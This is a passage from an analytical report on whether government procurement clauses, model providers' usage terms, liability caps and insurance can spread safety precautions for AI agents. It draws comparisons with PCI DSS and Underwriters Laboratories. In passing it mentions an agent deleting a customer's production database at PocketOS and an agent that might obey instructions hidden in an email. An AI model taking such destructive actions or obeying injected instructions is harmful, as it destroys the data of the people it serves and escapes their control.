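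| Tests against malicious instructions | Automated tests by the government, including tests of safety, but no mention of hidden instructions |
| Limited access | Limits on which people can see government data, but none on the agent's own permissions |
| Isolated execution | Separation of government data from other customers' data, but no sandbox for the agent |

The draft matched the leading firms' practice most closely on records and documents, which help people understand an accident afterwards. The clearest borrowing is the system card, which model providers customarily published before GSA mentioned it. GSA asked for existing commercial documentation in the draft, so a provider that already published a card might not have had to do anything new. The draft included much less on precautions that stop an agent from doing damage.

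One general term could have mattered more than the paragraph on agents. It would have required sellers to take "reasonable" technical and organisational measures to protect government data from loss or destruction. An agency might have invoked it if its agent deleted a database, as happened to PocketOS. Someone would then have had to decide which measures were reasonable, and an obvious way to do that is to look at what comparable sellers do. Vague contract terms could therefore hold sellers to the leading firms' practices without mentioning them.

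GSA revised the draft in June and issued a final clause at the end of September. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists agentic systems among the products the clause covers, along with chatbots and document tools in which a language model is an important feature. The clause does not apply to AI that contractors use only internally.

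The paragraph on agents remained, with more qualifications. According to Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), the seller must provide a summary of the agent's recorded actions, its choices between models, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. This duty applies only to the extent that the system performs and records these functions, so the seller of an agent that records little might have little to hand over. If a required capability doesn't exist when the contract begins, the seller can make its best effort to develop it and offer something else in the meantime. The clause also describes such a summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

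The seller must also report a change to the model within seven days of identifying that it materially weakens safety guardrails or makes outputs less truthful. It must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try a major new version for 30 days, or a minor one for 15, before the old version is withdrawn. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government can run its own automated tests for safety and other qualities and can suspend use of the model at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the seller fixed the problem.

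The right to test could be important because it lets the government examine the product as its own staff use it, with the tools and permissions that a model's system card leaves out. Its value depends on what the government chooses to test. An agency that tested only for political bias, for example, would not learn whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in an email.

### How far the federal terms reach

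The final clause overrides a seller's conflicting terms of service. It also includes a flow-down provision, which requires the seller to impose the same duties on certain subcontractors. This is how the bank's practice reached the hosting company. The seller must make its best efforts to vet these subcontractors and keep evidence, such as their written statements of compliance.

The final clause covers fewer subcontractors than the June draft did. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes four roles in that draft, from the developer of a model to the company delivering the finished product, each with its own duties. The final clause drops the roles and applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this, writing that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". A developer that publishes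 a model for others to run and never handles government data would probably have no duties under the clause.

GSA also recognised that a small seller can't control a large supplier. If another company decides to retire the model an agent runs on, the seller only has to pass on the news within five business days and make its best efforts to provide access to the replacement. An agent maker that builds on Claude or GPT could not realistically promise more, because it has no power to keep an old version running.

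Sellers influenced the clause they must obey. GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among its critics, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, and Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Civil liberties groups also objected to a requirement that models follow "unbiased AI principles", and GSA removed most of it. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government purchasing, proposed a test for which information about government use needs protection, and the final clause contains a very similar one. She expressed relief at the changes, according to Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

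A public agency wrote the norm, with help from the companies it was regulating and from several of their critics. This process is closer to how ISO 9000 developed than to one in which a few leading firms write the rules and buyers pass them on. It still gives the leading firms some influence, since large companies have the resources to study each draft and send detailed comments.

The clause is good evidence that a major buyer now asks about agents, but not yet that sellers have changed their agents in response. By early December 2026 it had been mandatory for less than two months, which is little time to redesign a product. Sellers could also add the required summaries only to the versions they sell to the government.

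Zava recommends that private buyers copy the parts of the clause on testing and model changes. If many did, sellers would have a stronger reason to offer the same terms to all their customers, as the bank's supplier did. But the proposal comes from one practitioner, who acknowledges that a private company lacks GSA's bargaining power.

### Audits as a condition of purchase

Brundage and colleagues propose that public buyers go beyond documents and summaries and require audits of frontier AI companies, those whose systems are at most a year behind the most capable. The requirements would be strictest for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. Outside experts would examine confidential information, check the company's safety claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. One subject of the audit would be unintended behaviour that harms users,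 their property or other people, which would cover an agent that deletes a customer's data.

Under the proposal, one outside examination can serve many customers, which also helped SOC 2 spread. The proposal could also strengthen the leading firms' influence, because an auditor who compares a company with the industry's best practice needs a standard for that practice, and the leading firms have written most of the possible ones.

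The paper acknowledges that there are too few qualified auditors, that companies need stronger incentives to submit to audits, and that audits could become box-ticking. It describes four levels of assurance and recommends starting with the first, which reflects the best of current practice. Its near-term goal for the most advanced developers is the second, which gives auditors deeper access and relies less on the company's word. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

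AI also changes faster than the things auditors usually examine. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding could become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. A purchasing department that checks a certificate once a year would need a way to learn that an audit had lapsed, and a plan for what to do with an agent that hundreds of employees were already using.

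The proposal also applies only to frontier companies, so a government that adopted it would directly affect Anthropic or OpenAI but not a typical agent maker that builds on their models. A buyer could insist that an agent run on an audited model, but the audit would not cover the permissions, approval steps and connections to other software that the agent maker had chosen. GSA's March draft did not require an outside audit, so the proposal remains a recommendation for now.

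### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

Buyers spread the leading firms' safety practices only if they want them, and not every buyer does. In 2026 the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic remove restrictions that the company considered necessary.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used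 the model.

In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that existing laws were not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Anthropic's representatives that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns, and gave the company three days to accept.

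Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic's challenges had different results. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the designation under the first law was arbitrary. The court also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain under the second law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude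 Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic was considering its options after the ruling (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, which is better evidence that a buyer's terms can change a company's conduct than anything yet known about GSA's clause. But the change was towards fewer limits, and it did not reach ordinary customers because Claude Gov was already a separate version with its own policy. Separate government versions could also keep GSA's safety terms from spreading.

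The exclusion extends to the department's contractors. The risk the appeals court accepted included contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems, so a contractor that had built an agent on Claude for those systems would have to replace the model. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Sellers that have watched this dispute may be more cautious about writing limits on use into government contracts.

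The department is an unusual customer because it has legal powers that no private buyer has. The dispute was also about how the customer could use the model, while most of the leading firms' advice on agents concerns accidents and attacks. A hospital that buys an agent to schedule appointments has no obvious reason to want weaker safeguards, except where approval requests slow its staff down.

However, GSA's March draft contained a similar demand. It would have let agencies use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing tasks because of the seller's policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic. After sellers objected, GSA dropped the broad licence in June and limited agencies to the purposes in each contract.

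The same March draft required sellers to report any change that weakened a model's safety guardrails. GSA apparently saw no conflict between this requirement and the ban on refusals, and for many tasks there may be none. But Anthropic objected to Claude's use in autonomous weapons because it believed Claude would make mistakes, so it regarded that limit on use as a safety precaution.

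## What model providers' terms require of companies that build on them

Suppliers can also set conditions for their customers. The Department of War could negotiate with Anthropic and then look for another supplier, but a small agent maker that builds on Claude or GPT usually has to accept the provider's standard terms. Providers may therefore be able to spread safety practices more easily than buyers can.

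### How payment card security spread

The payment card industry has used suppliers' terms in this way for two decades. In December 2004, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB combined their security programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its twelve main requirements include encrypting card numbers sent over public networks, limiting which employees can see them and logging who views them.

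Visa and Mastercard have no direct contract with most shops. They require the banks that process card payments to make merchants comply with the card security standard, and the banks write this duty into their merchant contracts. If a merchant loses card data, the network can fine the bank, which recovers the money from the merchant. After a breach at the shoe retailer Genesco, Visa collected more than $13 million from two banks, which recovered it from Genesco. The standard also requires merchants to get written agreements from any company that handles card data for them.

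A shop that refused to comply risked losing the ability to take cards, which most shops needed. Switching networks wouldn't have helped, because all five card networks used the same standard. Some US states later wrote parts of it into law. A 2007 Minnesota law banned merchants from keeping card security codes after a sale. Nevada required businesses that accept cards to follow the whole standard, and Washington protected compliant businesses from some claims by banks.

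PCI DSS supports the claim about leading firms better than ISO 9000 or SOC 2 does, because the dominant companies wrote the standard themselves. Its effect on breaches is less clear. In 2015 Verizon, which investigates breaches and assesses companies against the standard, reported that none of the breached companies it had investigated in ten years was fully compliant when it was breached. But Verizon also found that about four in five companies failed a check between their annual assessments, so most companies without a breach probably weren't compliant either. Investigators who know about a breach are also more likely to find a lapse. Assessors certified the retailer Target as compliant in September 2013, and about two months later thieves began stealing about 40 million card numbers from it. The standard probably prevented some thefts by stopping many shops from keeping data that thieves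 wanted, but the number of thefts prevented is hard to estimate.

### What the usage policies require

Model providers can change their terms quickly. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new policy on 8 October that took effect on 12 November. Customers had five weeks to prepare, whereas GSA's AI clause became mandatory about seven months after its first draft.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to its products, including end users of other companies' products that contain Claude. Its strictest rules cover recommendations about individuals in eleven areas, such as medicine, credit, insurance, housing and employment. For example, if a landlord uses an agent to rank rental applications, a qualified person with authority to change the ranking must review it before the landlord acts on it, and the landlord must tell applicants that AI was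 involved. Where the law allows, Anthropic waives the review for a few decisions that wholly favour the individual concerned, such as paying an insurance claim in full.

These rules have changed considerably in a year. In its 2025 update, Anthropic said they applied only to outputs shown to consumers, not to dealings between businesses. Under the current policy, they apply when a recommendation concerns an individual in one of the eleven areas. Anthropic has removed other uses from the high-risk list. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, notes that the old policy required human review and disclosure for automatically generated content meant for publication, and that the new list omits such content.

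The new policy also covers machines that act on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. If the machine loses its connection to Anthropic's services, it must stop or hold a safe state. The machine itself, or a controller independent of the model, must enforce limits on things like speed and force.

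Anthropic has no equivalent rules for agents that work only with software, so an agent with access to a company's production database does not need a way to stop it, as a robot arm does. Anthropic requires any agent that talks to consumers to disclose that it is AI, and makes users responsible for ensuring that their agents' actions comply with the policy. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* listed examples of banned uses, such as installing malware or making unauthorised payments. Nearly all of the examples involve deliberate misuse, not accidents like the one at PocketOS. The main precautions that Anthropic recommends for agents include narrow permissions, sandboxes and logs, but it does not make them general conditions of using Claude.

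OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, come closer to a general duty of care. They require users of OpenAI's agentic features to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. OpenAI does not specify how much oversight is appropriate, so that may depend on what other careful users do, as with the "reasonable" measures in GSA's draft.

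Companies that build on OpenAI's models must also follow its technical documentation and ensure that their users do too. On a strict reading, this could turn some of OpenAI's technical advice into a contractual duty. But a customer that skips a precaution the documentation only recommends would not obviously be in breach.

The providers agree more closely about decisions that affect people's lives. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies banned customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI had a similar rule for automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights, in fields such as employment and insurance. These rules support the first premise better than the firms' varied rules on approving an agent's actions. But Google asked for human "supervision", which could mean watching a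 stream of decisions, while Anthropic now requires a qualified person to review each recommendation before anyone acts on it.

### Passing the rules on and checking them

Providers also need their rules to reach the people who run the agents. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, an agent maker's users must follow the usage policy when using Claude, and the agent maker must warn them not to rely on Claude's factual claims without checking them. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 forbids customers from letting their users break OpenAI's policies, and makes customers responsible for everything those users do through their products. An agent maker therefore has good reason to copy the provider's restrictions into its own terms.

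Providers can pass on a rule more easily than they can check whether anyone follows it. Anthropic monitors the use of its products and can warn, limit, suspend or cut off a customer it suspects of breaking the policy. Rijo points out that the previous version of the policy referred to violations Anthropic had learned of, so the company now claims the right to act on less evidence. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. That total alone doesn't show how many belonged to businesses that had skipped a required review.

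Monitoring can detect violations of some rules more easily than others. Anthropic may recognise a request to write malware from what the customer sends to Claude, but a landlord's request to rank tenants looks the same whether or not a person checks the ranking afterwards. Anthropic could ask the landlord how the review works, because customers must answer its reasonable requests for information. The terms do not require regular outside assessments like those that large merchants undergo for PCI DSS.

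Under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic generally has no access to what customers send to Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms. For models it designates as "Covered Models", however, Anthropic can keep and review customers' data for safety reasons, even if it had previously agreed not to store that data.

A provider's strongest means of enforcing its terms is to cut off access to the model. An agent maker that loses access may have no working product until it moves to another model, which is a more immediate threat than a fine. But many companies already use several providers, and some could run an openly available model on their own computers, whereas merchants had no such alternative to the card networks.

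Providers can also use access as a reward. Anthropic lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards if they do legitimate work in cybersecurity or the life sciences and meet its eligibility rules. A similar programme could offer cheaper or wider access to agent makers that demonstrate narrow permissions and good logs. That would give agent makers a reason to adopt these precautions before an accident, and the provider would have to check each maker only once instead of checking every task.

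### The terms for coding agents

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) contains the most systematic comparison of terms for coding agents. It covers 14 documents for nine tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's Gemini tools. Two researchers read the documents independently and classified their clauses under ownership, responsibility and liability, data handling, and delegated use. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

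Treude found that the providers consistently gave users rights over what the tools produced and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. The providers differed more on who pays when something goes wrong. Replit and Cursor required users to cover the companies' losses from certain legal claims, while Anthropic's consumer terms limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid.

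The comparison is preliminary and covers only tools whose terms were public. Most of the documents are terms for individual users, so it is weaker evidence of what large businesses negotiate. But Treude's main criticism doesn't depend on the sample. The terms treat an agent's actions as the user's own, however much the agent did by itself. That made sense when a tool suggested a few lines of code and a programmer decided whether to keep them. An agent can now make dozens of changes overnight, and the programmer is still responsible for all of them.

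Treude also observes that these duties rarely appear in the products. A programmer may see them only when creating an account, if at all. The terms alone therefore probably do not lead many programmers to supervise their agents more carefully.

### Caps and indemnities

Anthropic and OpenAI generally limit what they owe a business customer to the fees it paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's limit also applies to negligence, and its terms exclude consequential losses such as lost profits and data. OpenAI makes an exception to its limit for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. For features still in testing, Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less, and OpenAI accepts no liability.

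The contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's costs if a third party makes a claim against it. Providers mainly promise to cover intellectual property claims, such as a claim that Claude's output infringes a copyright. Customers make wider promises. OpenAI's customers must cover third-party claims related to the applications they build, with no upper limit. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to the data they supply or to uses that break its policy. A person harmed by an agent could sue OpenAI, since the contracts' liability caps do not bind outsiders, but OpenAI could then require the agent maker to cover the costs.

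OpenAI won't indemnify a business customer against an intellectual property claim if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. This gives customers a financial reason to leave those features on, though only for this kind of claim. OpenAI could make its liability for accidents conditional in the same way, for instance by accepting a higher cap if the agent maker had used its recommended approval steps. Agent makers would then gain something by copying OpenAI's practice.

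### Contracts that companies negotiate

Large companies can negotiate more detailed terms. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) describes contracts with integrators, which are consultants or technology firms that build agents inside a client's own systems. The law firm recommends that the party able to make a decision generally bear more of the risk from it. If the integrator chose the model and set the agent's permissions, it should be responsible for failures that better design could have prevented. If the client insisted on a model against the integrator's advice, the integrator will want to be excused for failures that result.

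This principle is hard to apply because several parties may contribute to one failure. For example, the client might have supplied bad data just before the provider updated the model. Integrators also resist broad promises about how an agent will behave. They usually want to cap their liability at an amount based on their fees, sometimes with a higher "super cap" for certain kinds of loss. Mayer Brown notes that the fees may be small compared with the harm an agent could do, and that neither side can estimate the risk well.

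The firm's recommendations on oversight match the leading AI firms' safety advice much more closely than the providers' standard terms do. It suggests that the client decide which systems the agent may access and what it may do, and that the contract name who can suspend the agent. The client should have access to logs, records of tool use and the model version. Because an agent may respond differently each time it is given the same task, the parties should test it many times before accepting it.

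If many clients follow this advice, negotiated contracts could spread the leading firms' practices further than usage policies do. Lawyers would contribute to this spread, since a law firm that advises many companies can put similar clauses into all their contracts. This would be an example of the influence DiMaggio and Powell attribute to shared professional training. But Mayer Brown describes what contracts should contain, which is weak evidence of what most of them do contain, and a small business that buys a finished agent online is unlikely to negotiate.

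### Who pays for a $2 million loss

Suppose an agent makes a mistake that costs a client $2 million. The agent maker's contract with the client caps the agent maker's liability at $500,000. The provider's contract with the agent maker caps the provider's liability at $60,000, which is a year of fees at $5,000 a month. If each company pays up to its cap, the agent maker pays the client $500,000 and recovers $60,000 from the provider. The client then bears $1.5 million of the loss, the agent maker $440,000 and the provider $60,000.

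The provider might well pay less, because the agent maker would have to show that the provider was liable, and Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and lost data. The table also includes a smaller loss for comparison.

| Case | Client bears | Agent maker bears | Provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million loss, both caps paid in full | $1,500,000 | $440,000 | $60,000 |
| $2 million loss, provider owes nothing | $1,500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
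| $1 million loss, both caps paid in full | $500,000 | $440,000 | $60,000 |

Now suppose the $2 million accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $20,000 a year. The client's share of this is $15,000, the agent maker's $4,400 and the provider's $600. A precaution that halved the risk would save $10,000 a year in total, so it would be worth taking if it cost $2,000 a year.

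Whether anyone takes the precaution depends on who controls it. The client would save $7,500 and the agent maker $2,200, so either would pay for it. The provider would save only $300, so liability alone would not give it enough reason to pay. It might still act to protect its reputation, or because one improvement to a model can protect thousands of customers at a low cost per customer.

Leaving the client with the largest share of the losses can be sensible. The client can keep backups and limit what the agent can reach, and it would have less reason to do so if someone else paid for every loss. This arrangement is a problem when only the agent maker or the provider can prevent the accident. The client could offer to pay more for a safer agent, but it would struggle to identify one because companies test their models in different ways.

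The caps also weaken the incentive to limit the damage once an accident has begun. An undo function that reduced the loss from $2 million to $1 million would save the client $1 million but save the other two companies nothing. The delay that Railway added after the PocketOS deletion was this kind of precaution. A company whose liability has reached its cap gains only goodwill from such a precaution.

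If the loss fell on outsiders instead, the shares could be very different. If they sued the provider and won $2 million, and the provider had an indemnity like OpenAI's, the agent maker would owe the full amount. But if the agent maker had only $300,000 and no insurance that covered the claim, the provider would have to pay the other $1.7 million. That risk would give the provider a reason to check how careful its smaller customers were, or at least whether they had insurance.

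Wang warns that a provider may have "authority without consequence", because it controls the model but doesn't bear all the consequences of what an agent does in a particular business. Anthropic's terms fit this description fairly well. Anthropic can suspend an agent maker that it reasonably believes has broken the rules, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. Wang would give the deployer the final say over high-impact actions. The terms already leave the deployer with most of these decisions and most of the consequences, but give it little information about the model.

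An agent maker can also reduce its liability without making its agent any safer. In the example, the precaution would save the maker $2,200 a year and cost $2,000, a net gain of $200. Persuading the client to lower the liability cap from $500,000 to $100,000 would reduce the maker's expected loss by $4,000 a year, for little more than the cost of a lawyer's time. The accident would be just as likely, and the client would bear another $400,000 of the loss. A client that understood this would refuse or demand a lower price. This may be why Mayer Brown expects arguments over liability to shape whole deals until the market settles on standard terms.

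## How insurers spread electrical and computer security precautions

Insurance, like a cap on liability, shifts losses from one company to another. The insurer then has a strong reason to prevent those losses, but it doesn't run the buildings or software that cause them. To reduce claims, it has to change what its customers do.

### The insurer's tools

If the owner of a furniture warehouse wants fire insurance, the insurer can refuse to cover the building until it has sprinklers, or charge a lower premium once the owner installs them. The policy can state that the insurer will pay less or nothing after a fire if the owner had turned the sprinklers off. The insurer can also send an engineer, who may find that the owner has stacked sofas so high that they block the spray.

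Refusing coverage does little if another insurer will cover the warehouse without changes. A discount motivates the owner only if it is large compared with the cost of the sprinklers, and a condition works only if the owner knows about it and expects the insurer to enforce it. Inspection gives the insurer the best information, but an engineer's visit may cost more than the profit on a small policy.

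The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue think insurers can use these tools to do some of the work of regulators. In a short version of their argument from the Cato Institute, they say that government regulators usually have no better information than others and that nobody pays them for results. According to a review of the argument in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, insurers have large databases of past losses, and competition gives them a motive to reduce risk.

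Other legal scholars are sceptical. A warehouse owner with full insurance has less reason to pay for sprinklers, an effect economists call moral hazard. Discounts and policy conditions may restore some of the owner's care, but the warehouse could still be no safer than if the owner had no insurance. The sceptics think insurers face serious obstacles to doing better than that.

This objection is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. A small agent maker with $300,000 can't lose more than $300,000, even if its agent does $2 million of damage to other people. An insurer that covers the full $2 million has more to lose, so it could have reason to demand more care than the agent maker would take if uninsured.

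### Underwriters Laboratories

In 1893 the engineer William Henry Merrill inspected the electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair. Insurers agreed to cover the fair partly because of his inspections, according to *The Engineer and the World's Fair* (Underwriters Laboratories, 2019). A year later he founded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), with backing from fire insurers and some makers of electrical equipment.

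The laboratory soon changed what manufacturers did. Merrill recalled that after it criticised some of the standard sprinklers of the day, their makers visited and began to make the improvements. This kind of evidence supports the second premise, because an outside body named a fault and companies then corrected it. But it rests on the founder's memory, as reported in the company's own history.

By the 1910s UL had a settled procedure in which manufacturers applied for a test and sent in samples. About half of the products passed, and UL sent the favourable results to the insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins. From 1906 it also ran a label service, in which its inspectors visited factories to check that the goods on the production line matched the tested sample. An insurer could then look for a label instead of testing every lamp in a customer's shop. UL issued about 50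 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923.

UL separated its finances from the insurers in 1917 and has since depended on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tests. This could have made it lenient, but manufacturers paid whether their products passed or failed, and councils of outside experts, many from insurance companies, had to approve UL's findings.

Insurers' interests did not always match the public's. UL says its early work helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Asbestos resists fire, which mattered to fire insurers, but it later proved deadly to people who inhaled it. Insurance that covers a company's own losses from an agent could leave a similar gap, because the insurer would not compensate the driver whose booking disappeared.

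### One device from the laboratory to the electrical code

The arc-fault circuit interrupter shows how a precaution can go from an idea to a legal requirement. An ordinary circuit breaker cuts the power when too much current flows. But a damaged cord can spark, or arc, at several thousand degrees without drawing enough current, for long enough, to trip the breaker. The interrupter monitors the pattern of the current to distinguish the irregular arcs of a damaged wire from the regular arcs of motors and other working appliances.

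Lee, Trotta and King, engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, describe the device's development in *New Technology for Preventing Residential Electrical Fires*. The table follows their account.

| Date | Step | Organisation responsible |
|---|---|---|
| September 1995 | Study identifies arc detection as the most promising technology | UL, with sponsorship from the Commission |
| March 1996 | Research report on arc-fault breakers | UL, for the manufacturers' association |
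| December 1996 | Draft standard | Manufacturers, with UL's participation |
| 1997 | First devices for sale | Manufacturers |
| February 1999 | Final standard, UL 1699 | UL |
| 1999 | Electrical code requires the device for bedroom circuits in new homes from 2002 | National Fire Protection Association |

The manufacturers finished their draft in late 1996, which Trout and colleagues give as the date of UL's standard. UL engineer Dini (2001) writes in *Arc-Fault Circuit Interrupters* that UL based the final standard on its own research into how much current an arc needs to start a fire and what might trip the device by mistake.

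Insurers played only a small part in these events. An insurance company's survey of 660 electrical fires found that arcing caused over a third of them, and an employee of the insurer State Farm sent evidence to the committee that wrote the code. But even IBHS, a research institute for property insurers, says the work was urgent because the Commission was concerned about fires. The insurers' main contribution came a century earlier, when they backed the laboratory and, as Trout and colleagues note, formed the association that writes the code.

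The manufacturers had more influence. John Young, a Siemens employee, wrote the first rough draft of the standard, according to a case study from the American National Standards Institute. Leading firms therefore helped write a standard that later became law. However, they did so because a regulator had raised the problem, and an outside laboratory turned their draft into the final version.

The finished standard is specific enough that two laboratories could run its tests and expect the same result. The device must cut the power if it detects eight half-cycles of arcing (each about eight thousandths of a second) within half a second. To earn UL's listing, it must pass more than 75 tests. Some check that it detects dangerous arcs, including when other appliances mask the signal. Others check that it ignores dimmers and power tools, since homeowners might well remove a device that cut the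 power whenever someone used a drill. OpenAI's requirement that users provide "appropriate" oversight of their agents is too vague to test this consistently.

### What happened to electrical fires

Trout and colleagues credit standards like this one with saving lives. They report that home fires involving electrical failures fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. They also report that the Commission's engineers thought the device could prevent at least half of electrical fires. ASHI (2024), a society of home inspectors, attached yearly figures from the National Fire Protection Association to a position statement, and these figures make the decline harder to interpret.

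| Year | Home fires involving electrical failures | Relevant event |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 75,000 | |
| 1996 | 63,400 | Manufacturers finish their draft standard |
| 1998 | 57,900 | |
| 1999 | 46,000 | Fire departments begin using a new reporting system |
| 2002 | 54,300 | Code requirement takes effect |
| 2016 | 45,300 | |

Fires fell by 18,100 between 1996 and 2016, and about two-thirds of that fall appeared in 1999 alone, three years before the code requirement. The reporting system changed in 1999, and few departments used the new one at first, so the association calls its estimates for 1999 to 2001 highly uncertain. In *Home Structure Fires Involving Electrical Distribution or Lighting Equipment*, Hall (2008), one of the association's analysts, was sceptical of a similar drop in fires involving wiring, lamps and cords, because the new form had changed how departments recorded the equipment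 involved.

The 17% fall between 2002 and 2016 is more useful, because the reporting system stayed the same and the requirement was in force. The device may have contributed, but the original rule covered only bedroom circuits in new homes, and Lee and colleagues thought older homes with deteriorating wiring could benefit especially. Reported home fires of all kinds fell by 51% between 1980 and 2018, according to *Home Structure Fires* (Ahrens, 2019), while electrical ones fell by 40% between 1980 and 2016. The slower decline in electrical fires suggests that much of the improvement came from something other than electrical standards. Electrical News' *U.S. Sees Significant Drop in Home Electrical Fires and Related Deaths/Injuries* attributes part of the improvement to smoke alarms, for example.

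Home builders have also disputed the case for the requirement. Their association, NAHB (2017), argues that the Commission's reports counted several times more incidents than later reports did. Builders pay for the devices, so they have a reason to play down the benefits. Electrical malfunction fires in residential buildings rose by 2% between 2014 and 2023, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Residential Building Fire Causes (2014-2023)*, but the number of homes also grew, so the rise doesn't show that the device fails.

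The Commission's staff tested interrupters from several manufacturers, and all of them detected dangerous arcs without tripping by mistake. The interrupters probably prevent some fires, but the national figures don't show how many, even though the country has counted its fires for decades and an interrupter is much easier to test than an AI agent.

### Cyber insurance before 2020

Cyber insurance covers losses from computer break-ins, such as the cost of restoring files or notifying customers. In 2001 the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that insurers would reward companies for good security with lower premiums. Woods and Moore tested predictions like this one in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* They interviewed nine underwriters, the employees who decide whether to insure a customer and at what price, in the Lloyd's of London market. They also drew on studies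 of policies, application forms, prices and claims. Their evidence, which ends in 2019, suggests that all four tools worked poorly.

Insurers could rarely put pressure on a customer by refusing cover. Most companies buy cyber insurance through a broker, and brokers sent applicants to the insurers with the least demanding application process, so an underwriter who asked harder questions risked losing the business. The card networks had avoided this problem by writing one standard together, but Woods and Moore think insurers that did the same would probably break competition law.

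Insurers also did little to reward security with lower prices. In one of the studies, 45% of the pricing formulas insurers filed with US regulators ignored a customer's security. Underwriters at Lloyd's offered discounts, but they based them on a general impression and could not price individual precautions. One underwriter said that a customer would not get even 10% off for keeping good logs.

Discounts may have little effect because a precaution can save the insurer less than it saves the company. Suppose a company expects to lose an average of $100,000 a year to cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach, so the insurer would expect to pay $28,000 and the company $72,000. Halving the risk would save the insurer $14,000 and the company $36,000.

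| Yearly cost of the precaution | Does the company buy it without a discount? | Could a discount of up to $14,000 change that? |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Yes | No, the company buys it anyway |
| $45,000 | No | Yes, if the discount is more than $9,000 |
| $60,000 | No | No, it costs more than it saves |

The discount matters only when the precaution costs between $36,000 and $50,000. Without insurance, the company would have bought the $45,000 precaution anyway, because it would have saved the full $50,000. The discount here only restores the care that insurance had removed, as the sceptics argue.

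Policies also contained few conditions about security. Clauses that withdraw cover from customers who fail to install software updates are "mysteriously absent", according to Woods and Moore. Brokers usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain more by negotiating wider cover than by accepting stricter conditions for a lower price. Insurers also need customers to trust them to pay claims. When Columbia Casualty refused to pay Cottage Health System because Cottage had not updated its systems, many in the industry thought the hospital group should have negotiated that condition out of its contract.

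Most insurers used a questionnaire instead of an inspection. A questionnaire is a weak check even if the customer answers honestly. Suppose an insurer asks whether a company uses multi-factor login, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The person filling in the form answers yes because everyone uses it for email, and nobody mentions an old server that two contractors still log into with only a password. The insurer learns about the server only after someone has broken in through it.

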